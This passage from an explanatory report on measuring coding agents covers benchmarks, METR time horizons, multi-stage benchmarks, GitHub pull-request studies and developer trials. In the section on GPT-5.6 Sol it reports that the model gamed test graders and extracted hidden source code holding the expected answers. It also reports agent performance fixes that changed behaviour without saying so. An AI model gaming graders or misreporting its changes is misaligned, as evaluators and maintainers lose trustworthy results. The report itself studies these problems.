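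Real-SWE's main weakness is that it has only ten tasks. If an agent always solves some kinds of task and never solves others, a score of 38.8% on ten tasks has a standard error of about 15 points. First and second place differ by four attempts out of 80. The models also differ, since Snowflake's best agent used Claude Opus 5, which Specific Labs did not test.

Both benchmarks were built by companies with a commercial interest in the results. The agent that solved 62 tasks was Snowflake's own product, Cortex Code, in a mode that customers cannot yet use. With the same model, it only matched the pass rates of Claude Code and Cursor, although it cost less. Specific Labs pays to license private codebases, which are worth more if AI developers believe that public tasks are too easy.

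The results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of tasks and counting rule can change a single model's figures.

| Benchmark | What the figure counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-led benchmark | Average share of criteria met | 69.9% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Average score with partial credit | 63.7% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Average score, zero if a blocker fails | 42.8% |
| Real-SWE | Attempts that succeed | 33.8% |
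| Alibaba-led benchmark | Tasks with every criterion met | 26.4% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Runs with full credit | 23.4% |

Tasks and harnesses differ between benchmarks, so the cleanest comparisons are within a single benchmark. On both the Alibaba-led benchmark and ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same code scores more than 40 points lower when the grading requires a complete result.

### Who can check a private benchmark

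OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro because anyone can read the tasks. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking for faulty grading criteria. Epoch AI takes its results for FrontierCode version 1.1 from Cognition's own data and marks the benchmark "Not enough info".

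Artificial Analysis provides a partial check by independently running 132 tasks from version 2.0. This makes it harder for a company to publish a flattering score for its own agent. It does less to test the grading, because Artificial Analysis uses Cognition's tasks, as well as Cognition's scanner and AI judge for detecting cheating. Any unreasonable blocker would also apply in the independent run.

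Toptal has published 24 of its 100 tasks with their graders and keeps the other 76 private. If it chose the 24 at random and 10 of the 100 graders were faulty, the chance that all 10 were among the private tasks would be only about 6%. A fault rate of 30%, OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro, would almost certainly show up in the public sample. The sample would not be a reliable check if a builder published its best tasks and kept the doubtful ones private.

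*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) uses existing public tasks and includes its rubrics, the AI judge's instructions and the verdict on each criterion. Readers can check the verdicts behind each score, but using public tasks brings back the risk that models have seen the answers.

A company can avoid much of this problem by testing agents on its own merged changes, as Snowflake did, because its engineers can inspect every task while the code stays private. Snowflake has automated every stage of building a task except writing the description, though people still review the result. A company that follows this approach would have to include the kinds of change Snowflake filtered out to learn how an agent handles them.

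## Long tasks, repeated changes and reliability

Testing an agent on a company's merged changes shows how well the agent handles one change at a time. Without code review, the agent would also take on longer jobs and build on its own earlier work, so later changes could depend on a mistake nobody had noticed.

### How METR measures time horizons

The time horizon is the best-known measure of how agents perform on long tasks. METR also used it to compare test results with maintainers' decisions, and usually reports it for success rates of 50% and 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

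METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays professionals averaging about five years' experience to do the task, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). An agent then attempts each task six times.

METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives a probability of success for a task of any length. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The curve can be written as:

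odds of success = (*H* / *t*)^*β*

Here *t* is the task's length, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 1 at a 50% success rate and 4 at 80%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve gives odds of 4.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the code, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. A maintainer who knows the project might need much less time.

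The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences. Software scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement, and very few tasks are "punishing", meaning that a single mistake can ruin the attempt, as it often can in work on a live database.

### Where the measurements stop being reliable

Time horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

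METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and the newest models fail few. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

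Changing the tasks can also change an estimate. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% when METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks and focused on long, difficult work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful.

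Progress on companies' own work may be slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The period is short, and OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, so both measurements could be right. A company considering dropping review would still learn more from data on real work than from METR's chart.

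### From 50% to 99%

Few companies could ship unreviewed changes that fail half the time. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older task suite but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% standard does not address reliability at all, and that there are no data for success rates of 95% or 99%.

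METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate. If 1% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could score no higher than 99%.

The curve can still illustrate how much the time horizon shrinks at 99% success. Mythos Preview's horizons are about 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%. The curve passes through both points if (16/3)^*β* = 4, so *β* is about 0.83. The odds at 99% success are 99 to 1, so the task length is 16 hours divided by 99^(1/0.83), or roughly four minutes.

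| Success rate | Task length on the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | about 70 minutes |
| 95% | about 27 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last three rows are illustrative, because they extend the curve outside the range METR measured. They also start from a lower bound, since METR gives the 50% horizon as "at least" 16 hours. A higher 50% horizon would not necessarily improve the 99% figure. If the 50% horizon were 30 hours and the 80% horizon were still 3 hours, the curve would be flatter and the 99% figure would fall below one minute.

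The same calculation for Opus 4.5 gives about seven seconds. That is hard to believe, because METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported success rates of almost 100% on very short tasks for earlier models. The four-minute figure is therefore no safer than the 16-hour one as a limit on what to ship without review.

Length is only part of what makes a task hard. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could recognise the first group could rely on GPT-5 for those tasks far more than its average success rate suggests.

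*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* offers some clues about which tasks those might be. Across 14,922 runs, agents tended to succeed when the reference solution was less spread out across the project and touched less central code. Central code here means code that is complex, changes often, or has many connections to other parts of the program. But to use these clues, a company would have to predict which code a new request will affect, and the study did not test whether that works.

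### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it counted the model's attempts to game the grader. The model gamed the grader more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
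|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts them as failures. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains why the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

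The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant to unsupervised shipping, because an agent that copies the expected answer has not done the job. The figure may understate what the model could do if it followed the rules. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate could differ in a company's own setup.

### How errors accumulate between checks

Suppose an agent does ten tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, and nobody checks the work until the end. If the results are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8^10, or 11%. For an 80% chance that all ten succeed, each task would need a 97.8% chance of success.

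The harm also depends on whether the tasks build on each other. If they are separate, eight of the ten succeed on average. If each builds on the last and one failure ruins everything after it, only about 3.6 results are sound on average (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^10). A reviewer who caught the first failure would prevent the later failures it causes.

Real results are not independent, partly because agents correct their own mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to better reliability and adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. If the agent in the example repaired half its failures, its success rate per task would rise to 90%, and its chance of ten successes to 35%. But an agent can only repair failures it notices. Without human review, users get the failures that both the agent and the automated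 tests missed.

Failures can also have a shared cause. An agent that misunderstands a company's tax rules may repeat the mistake in every change that involves tax. In the extreme case, all ten tasks succeed together, with a probability of 80%, or fail together, with a probability of 20%. The average is still two failures in ten, but the failures happen together, perhaps after the company has stopped checking because of a long run of good results.

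METR's figures also suggest that errors do not build up at a steady rate. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, doubling the task's length would square the agent's chance of success. A 16-hour horizon at 50% would then imply a horizon of about 5 hours at 80%, but Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about 3 hours. This gap makes sense if some short tasks are hard and some long ones are easy, as GPT-5's results suggest.

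### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts agents with an empty folder and has them keep extending their own code, rather than resetting it before each task. Its 36 problems have three to eight stages each, for a total of 196 stages.

In one problem, the agent first builds a tool for searching Python files. It then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. If it builds the first version around Python alone, it will have to rewrite much of the program later. At each stage it sees only the new requirements and its existing code. It never sees the tests, which check what the program does, not how the agent organised it.

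Under the strictest rule, a stage counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier stages. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, solving 14.8% of stages. It solved 28.1% when tests from earlier stages did not count, and 66.8% when only core-feature tests counted. No model solved a whole problem. The comparison does not include later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

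Across the models, the pass rate on core features fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems progressed, while the cost of each stage more than doubled. Poor earlier code probably contributed, but later requirements may also have been harder, and a run that crashed scored zero on all its remaining stages.

Orlanski and colleagues measured the decay of the code in two ways. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Erosion* is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They calculate each function's weight as:

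weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so it rises with every branch. A function's weight is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of a program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 12 has a weight of 120, and five 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 have a weight of 20 each. A program made up of these six functions has an erosion of 120/220, or 55%.

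Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The main function of one program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent had written nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of putting the shared part in one place.

The researchers also measured 473 Python repositories. Erosion rose over time in 53% of them, so human projects decay too, but agents' code was on average twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. The speed of decay is harder to compare because a SlopCodeBench stage adds a whole set of features, while a human commit may be a small edit.

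Instructions made a large difference to code quality. One prompt listed bad habits for the agent to avoid, and another made it write a plan first.

| Code | Average erosion | Average verbosity | Stages solved, strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human repositories | 0.34 | 0.19 | not applicable |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid bad habits | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
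| GPT-5.5, told to plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

With either prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human repository, but the model solved fewer stages. Neither prompt generally stopped the code from getting worse between stages. Cleaner code did not lead to more working programs over three to eight stages. It might over years of maintenance, but SlopCodeBench is too short to show that.

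EvoClaw, a similar benchmark, starts from the histories of existing open-source projects and has agents build on their own changes across 98 milestones. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. Those agents started with a structure that people had designed, so good human design evidently does not prevent the decline.

### Rebuilding a whole program

In SlopCodeBench, the requirements arrive in stages. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives agents one much larger job, rebuilding an existing program from scratch. The agent gets the program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and it can use any programming language. An agent porting software to another language, as in the port of Bun to Rust, can at least read the original code.

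The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. They have a median of 8,635 lines of code and 770 hidden tests. An AI agent wrote the tests by running each original program on many inputs and recording what the program did. The tests check only behaviour that the agent being evaluated could have discovered by running the original, so, unlike some tests in SWE-bench Verified, they can't reject a solution for using the wrong function name.

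None of the nine models fully rebuilt any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%). Passing every test is a strict standard, since a program with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests would pass them all only 46% of the time. But Yang and colleagues warn against treating a high partial score as nearly finished work, because a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

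More recent results use the partial score. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, the AI company Cohere published tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in October 2026. A single agent passed an average of 52.1% of the tests per program, or 57.7% when instructed to investigate, build and then verify. The best team of agents reached 63.6%. Most of the teams' gain came from having several agents explore different parts of the original program while a lead agent wrote the code. Teams of only Sol agents cost four to seven times as much as one agent. These averages don't indicate whether any program was complete, so they can't be compared with Opus 4.7's 3%.

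Yang and colleagues also found that models tended to put a whole program in one large file, unlike the human programmers. ProgramBench does not penalise this, but if a company kept the program, an agent would have to work with that structure for each later change.

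## What happened to agents' pull requests on GitHub

Coding agents open pull requests in public GitHub repositories, where anyone can see who merged a change, how quickly, and whether someone later reverted it. Benchmarks end at grading, so they don't record any of this. Li, Zhang and Hassan collected agents' pull requests in a dataset called AIDev, which several research groups have used to study how agents' code fares in real projects.

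### How AIDev identifies agents' work

The full 2026 release has about 930,000 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Most of the findings come from a subset limited to repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is GitHub's version of a bookmark, so the count roughly measures popularity). In this subset, agents opened 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025. The agents are OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code.

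*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules AIDev uses to detect an agent. The clearest sign is a bot account, which Devin and Copilot each have. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually work through the account of the developer who launched them. For these, AIDev relies on other clues, such as a branch name that starts with "codex/" or "cursor/", a link to the agent's session together with evidence that the agent wrote the code, or an explicit statement that an agent did the work. A line crediting an AI as co-author is not enough, since a person may have written the code with only some help.

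Some agents leave no such trace, so the "human" pull requests in these studies probably include a few that agents wrote. Nachuma and Zibran (2026) add in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* that the dataset does not separate agents that acted on their own from those that a person had set to work.

Later collections cover newer agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses version 4 of AIDev, which adds Google's Jules. Peng and colleagues applied the detection rules to another ten months of data from the original 2,807 repositories.

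| Collection | Latest pull requests | Agents | Agent pull requests in popular repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDev version 3 | 30 July 2025 | 5 | 33,596 |
| AIDev version 4 | 24 October 2025 | 6 | 71,677 |
| Extension by Peng and colleagues | 1 June 2026 | 5 | 78,696 |

### Merge rates, and why they do not rank the agents

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in the AIDev dataset. When the data was collected, 71.5% had been merged, 21.6% had been closed without merging, and 6.9% were still open.

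| Agent (December 2024 to July 2025) | Pull requests | Merged | Documentation merged | Bug fixes merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 92% | 82% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 75% | 57% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 71% | 43% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 61% | 42% |

Across all five agents, projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Codex opened 65% of all the pull requests, so the overall merge rate mostly reflects its results. The merge rate for the other four agents together was 51%.

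Differences in the types of tasks explain almost none of the gap between Codex's and Copilot's merge rates. Bug fixes made up 40% of Copilot's pull requests and 20% of Codex's, but if Copilot had attempted Codex's mix of tasks and kept its own merge rate for each type, its overall rate would still have been about 43%. This calculation does not account for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same type.

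Who decides whether to merge probably matters more. Qi and colleagues checked who had merged agents' performance fixes (changes meant to make software faster or more efficient). The developer whose account opened the pull request also merged it for 81% of the merged Codex fixes, 84% of Claude Code's and 95% of Cursor's. Copilot, Devin and Jules open pull requests from bot accounts. Whenever the account that merged their fixes was recorded, it was a different one, though it may have belonged to the person who had asked for the work. Developers using Codex may also have discarded bad attempts before opening a pull request, and AIDev has no record of those.

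The agents also worked in different repositories, some of which merge nearly everything an agent submits. Qi and colleagues grouped performance fixes by how often the repository merged other pull requests from agents. The table leaves out fixes that were still open in October 2025.

| Repository's merge rate for other agent pull requests | Codex fixes merged | Copilot fixes merged |
|---|---|---|
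| Up to 40% | 32% | 37% |
| 40% to 67% | 53% | 32% |
| 67% to 79% | 63% | 69% |
| 79% to 91% | 68% | 64% |
| Over 91% | 96% | 79% |
| All repositories | 73% | 50% |

Codex leads Copilot by 23 points overall, but the two agents are within 6 points of each other in three of the five groups, and Copilot is ahead in two of those. The grouping may hide some real difference in quality, because a repository that receives poor work from an agent will merge less of it. Even so, much of Codex's lead seems to come from which repositories people used it in.

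A rejected pull request is not clear evidence of bad code either. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests from all five agents and looked for the main reason each was rejected. In 38% of cases, no person had meaningfully engaged with the pull request, and in 23%, another pull request already did the same work. Failed builds or tests accounted for 17%, while reviewers called the code wrong or incomplete in only about 5%. Some of the neglected pull requests may also have contained bad code, but nobody left a comment saying so.

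### Agents and people in the same projects

Comparing agents with people in the same repositories removes some of these differences. Peng and colleagues took 1,130 performance pull requests written by agents from December 2024 to June 2026 and matched them by week with 1,130 written by people. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's.

Qi and colleagues found a wider gap in five repositories that received many pull requests from both agents and people between January and June 2025. These projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests, almost all of which came from Devin, and 80% of the people's. But many of the people had merged their own pull requests without anyone else's approval.

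| In the five repositories | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, of those approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, of those not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Agents' and humans' pull requests have about the same merge rate if only merges by someone other than the author count. The human merge rate of 80% therefore partly reflects who had permission to merge.

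In one of the five projects, crewAI, Devin opened a pull request that deleted two lines of code which, according to its description, duplicated text sent to a language model. Two minutes later a maintainer's account posted a review written by AI agents. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

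*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) measured how much the repository matters, mainly for the time between opening a pull request and merging or closing it. Russo used the logarithm of this time so that a few very long waits would not dominate, and split its variation into a part from differences between repositories' typical waits and a part from differences between pull requests in the same repository. The first part would be zero if every repository had the same typical wait.

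Differences between repositories accounted for half of the variation in outcomes for agents' pull requests up to July 2025. After Russo adjusted for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the repository's popularity, language, activity, size and age, the share was 39%. Leaving out one unusual repository lowers it to 31%.

Russo also compared agents with people in 280 repositories that had enough pull requests from both. How long a pull request took varied more between repositories for agents, with a variance 1.76 times as large as for people (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). Where waits run to several hours, an agent's pull request typically takes about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average, and a person's takes about 2.2 times as long. Rejection also varied more between repositories for agents, with a variance ratio of 2.39.

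It is unclear why merge rates varied between repositories. Most of the repositories had pull requests from only one agent, so some of the variation could come from differences between agents. Agents' pull requests also varied more in size between repositories than people's did, and authors set the size before anyone reviews the change. Written rules explain little of the variation, because only 7 of 316 repositories had a policy on agents' contributions in force when an agent opened a pull request there. A company therefore cannot assume that an agent's merge rate in other people's projects will hold in its own.

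### Merges with no sign of review

These merges put code into real projects, whereas METR's maintainers gave hypothetical verdicts. But a merge is evidence of human judgement only if somebody looked at the change, and many of these merges happened very fast. Nachuma and Zibran found that half of Codex's resolved pull requests had a decision in under an hour, compared with 9 hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot.

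Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Among those with no review or comment, the share was 80%. Those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Only 39.7% of agents' pull requests, merged or not, had a review or comment from an account other than the one that opened them.

In repositories where both agents and people contributed, 9.6% of agents' resolved pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's.

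Two minutes is long enough to read a one-line change, and a developer could have read a longer one in the agent's own interface before opening the pull request, so the GitHub record can't show that nobody read the code. A comment isn't proof that somebody read it either, since a person's account can post AI-written reviews. At crewAI, the maintainer's account posted them on 220 of 283 agent pull requests, and on 162 of those 220, the AI-written review was the only comment from another account.

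Qi and colleagues found the same pattern among performance fixes up to October 2025. Developers had merged 306 of their own agents' fixes, 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of those fast merges had no human text. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying audio, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it, but the code checks a stored value that it never sets, so it recomputes the data every time.

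### Reverts and upkeep after the merge

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged code for 90 days. The study started with 37,623 pull requests, made up of the 33,596 in AIDev's popular repositories and 4,027 from people over the same period. For each merged change, Kraishan found the file it altered most and searched that file's later history for commits (saved changes) whose messages indicated a revert.

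| Author (December 2024 to July 2025) | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from humans in their odds of a revert. Codex's odds were half the human odds, and Devin's were 1.31 times the human odds.

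These rates are imprecise. A revert in the file's history might undo somebody else's change to the same file, which would inflate the rate for files that many people edit. The search also misses cases where someone rewrote the code without mentioning a revert. Nachuma and Zibran chose not to use reverts as a main outcome because a project may undo working code during a redesign.

The comparison between Codex and people also mixes different repositories. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories where agents had also worked, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories. At least 8,000 of the Codex changes in the table must have come from other repositories. Some of these may have been small projects where one developer merged everything within minutes and no one else was there to notice a fault. Codex's low rate could reflect better code, easier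 tasks or less scrutiny.

Kraishan does not report a separate revert rate for changes that nobody reviewed, which would be the most useful figure for a company considering dropping review. The reported rates also do not measure how much harm the reverted changes did.

Kraishan also searched the added code for security smells, which are patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written into the program. The search covered 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Kraishan found at least one smell in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Passwords and other hardcoded credentials accounted for much of the difference, at 0.9% for agents and 2.2% for people.

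Claude Code was the exception, with smells in 9.5% of its pull requests. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans, so there was far more code that could contain a smell. The differences per line were negligible for all five agents. A pattern search can't show whether an attacker could exploit what it finds, and it misses weaknesses that depend on how different parts of a program interact. An early version of the search counted ordinary import statements as a security problem, which inflated one category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it.

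To measure upkeep, Kraishan counted later commits to the most-changed file and divided by the size of the original change. By this measure, no agent's code needed more upkeep than people's, and Claude Code's needed much less, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines against 5.3 for people. Most of that gap could come from dividing by size, which gives larger changes a lower rate for the same number of commits. Two later commits are 0.4 per 100 lines for a 495-line change and 3.8 for a 52-line one. A file may also have few later commits because nobody uses it.

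### Thirty merged performance fixes, run again

Qi and colleagues tested merged code more directly. They examined 30 merged performance fixes, because the claimed benefit of such a fix can be measured. For each one, they built the program before and after the fix and timed the same operation on three sizes of workload, running each version 12 times. A fix counted as successful if, on the largest workload, it reduced the operation's running time by a statistically significant margin of at least 5% and achieved any figure promised in the pull request.

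Eighteen of the 30 fixes sped up the program as promised. Three sped it up by less than the promised figure, six made no real difference, and three made it slower. Most of the fixes had promised no specific figure, which made the standard easier to meet. Four of the ten that promised a figure reached it.

The researchers also generated tests for the changed lines and compared the program's output before and after each fix. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the program's behavior in a way the description did not mention. In ten of those, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. One fix to a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active. Another made a search in a Java library miss some existing entries, and the project had to repair it later.

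The pull requests' own tests did not include any of these inputs, and they were also poor evidence of a speed-up. The tests would run on the old code for 28 of the fixes. For 17 of those, they passed on the old code too, so they would have passed whether or not the fix worked. For four fixes, the tests failed on the version the project had merged.

These proportions don't estimate how often agents' merged code is faulty. Qi and colleagues chose the 30 fixes from those that changed a test, and needed programs they could build and run without a network, database or special hardware. This favoured small fixes, whose gains can easily be too small to notice in the program as a whole. Performance is also unusually hard to judge by reading code. But the unmentioned changes in behaviour would matter in any kind of pull request, and they had got past whatever checks the projects applied.

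Maintainers may still have picked the better fixes. The researchers also reran 23 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement, and only 6 of the claims held up. They warn against comparing this result with the 18 of 30, because they selected and tested the two groups differently.

### Comparing the field with benchmarks

On GitHub, the rankings of the five agents by merge rate and by revert rate partly agree, with a correlation of 0.8 and Codex first on both. Five agents are too few for this to be strong evidence, and the repositories where Codex was used could have improved both of its rates. The order also changes with the type of task. Cursor is second on merge rate overall, but fifth of six on the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied.

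Comparing these rankings with a benchmark's is harder. AIDev labels each pull request with a product, such as Cursor, while a benchmark score is for a specific model, harness and effort setting. The products also changed during the months AIDev covers, and the benchmark results from late 2026 are for newer models. So nobody could fairly match Copilot's 43.0% or Devin's 14.5% with one benchmark score.

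A fairer test would compare agents within the same repositories. In Russo's data, 107 of 392 repositories had pull requests from more than one agent, so this is possible in principle, though developers still chose which agent got each task. Russo also suggests a test that a company could run on its own code. The company would give an agent a trial period in one repository and compare how long the agent's and people's pull requests took to resolve. It could then check whether those times predicted later reverts, repairs and abandoned work better than the agent's benchmark score did. Russo expects that they would, but has not tested this.

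## Trials and company records of developers working with agents

Researchers have used trials to measure the time developers spend instructing an agent, reading its code and repairing it. GitHub's records don't include those hours. One company also gave researchers access to records of its engineers' output and code review. People were supervising most of this work, so the results are better evidence about supervised agents than about unsupervised ones.

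### METR's first trial, in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

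The trial measured the percentage change in working time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers forecast an *S* of −24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted larger savings, of 39% and 38%. The measured *S* was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. For a task that took two hours without AI, the developers expected to need 91 minutes with it but needed about 143. After the trial, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

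The slowdown result is out of date because much better models have replaced the ones in the trial. Becker and colleagues already warned in 2025 that many of the likely causes were specific to experienced developers working on mature projects. The gap between how fast developers thought they worked and their measured speed is still relevant to a company that asks its engineers whether agents are saving time.

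The timings included work after code review. Developers submitted their changes to the project's usual reviewers and made the corrections the reviewers requested, so the trial measured how long it took to meet the project's normal standard. It did not measure how many mistakes in the AI's drafts the developers and reviewers caught. A company that stopped reviewing would save some of that time, but the mistakes would stay in the code.

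### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The results now leaned towards a speed-up, but neither group's result was statistically significant.

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
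| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers these later estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could do in two hours but would take a person twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

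Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI would cut the time by 5% for eight of them and by 80% for the other two. Using AI for all ten would take 16 hours instead of 20, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving would be only 5%.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure.

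Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken them. Some also reported that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI, and a comparison of hours would not measure that difference.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

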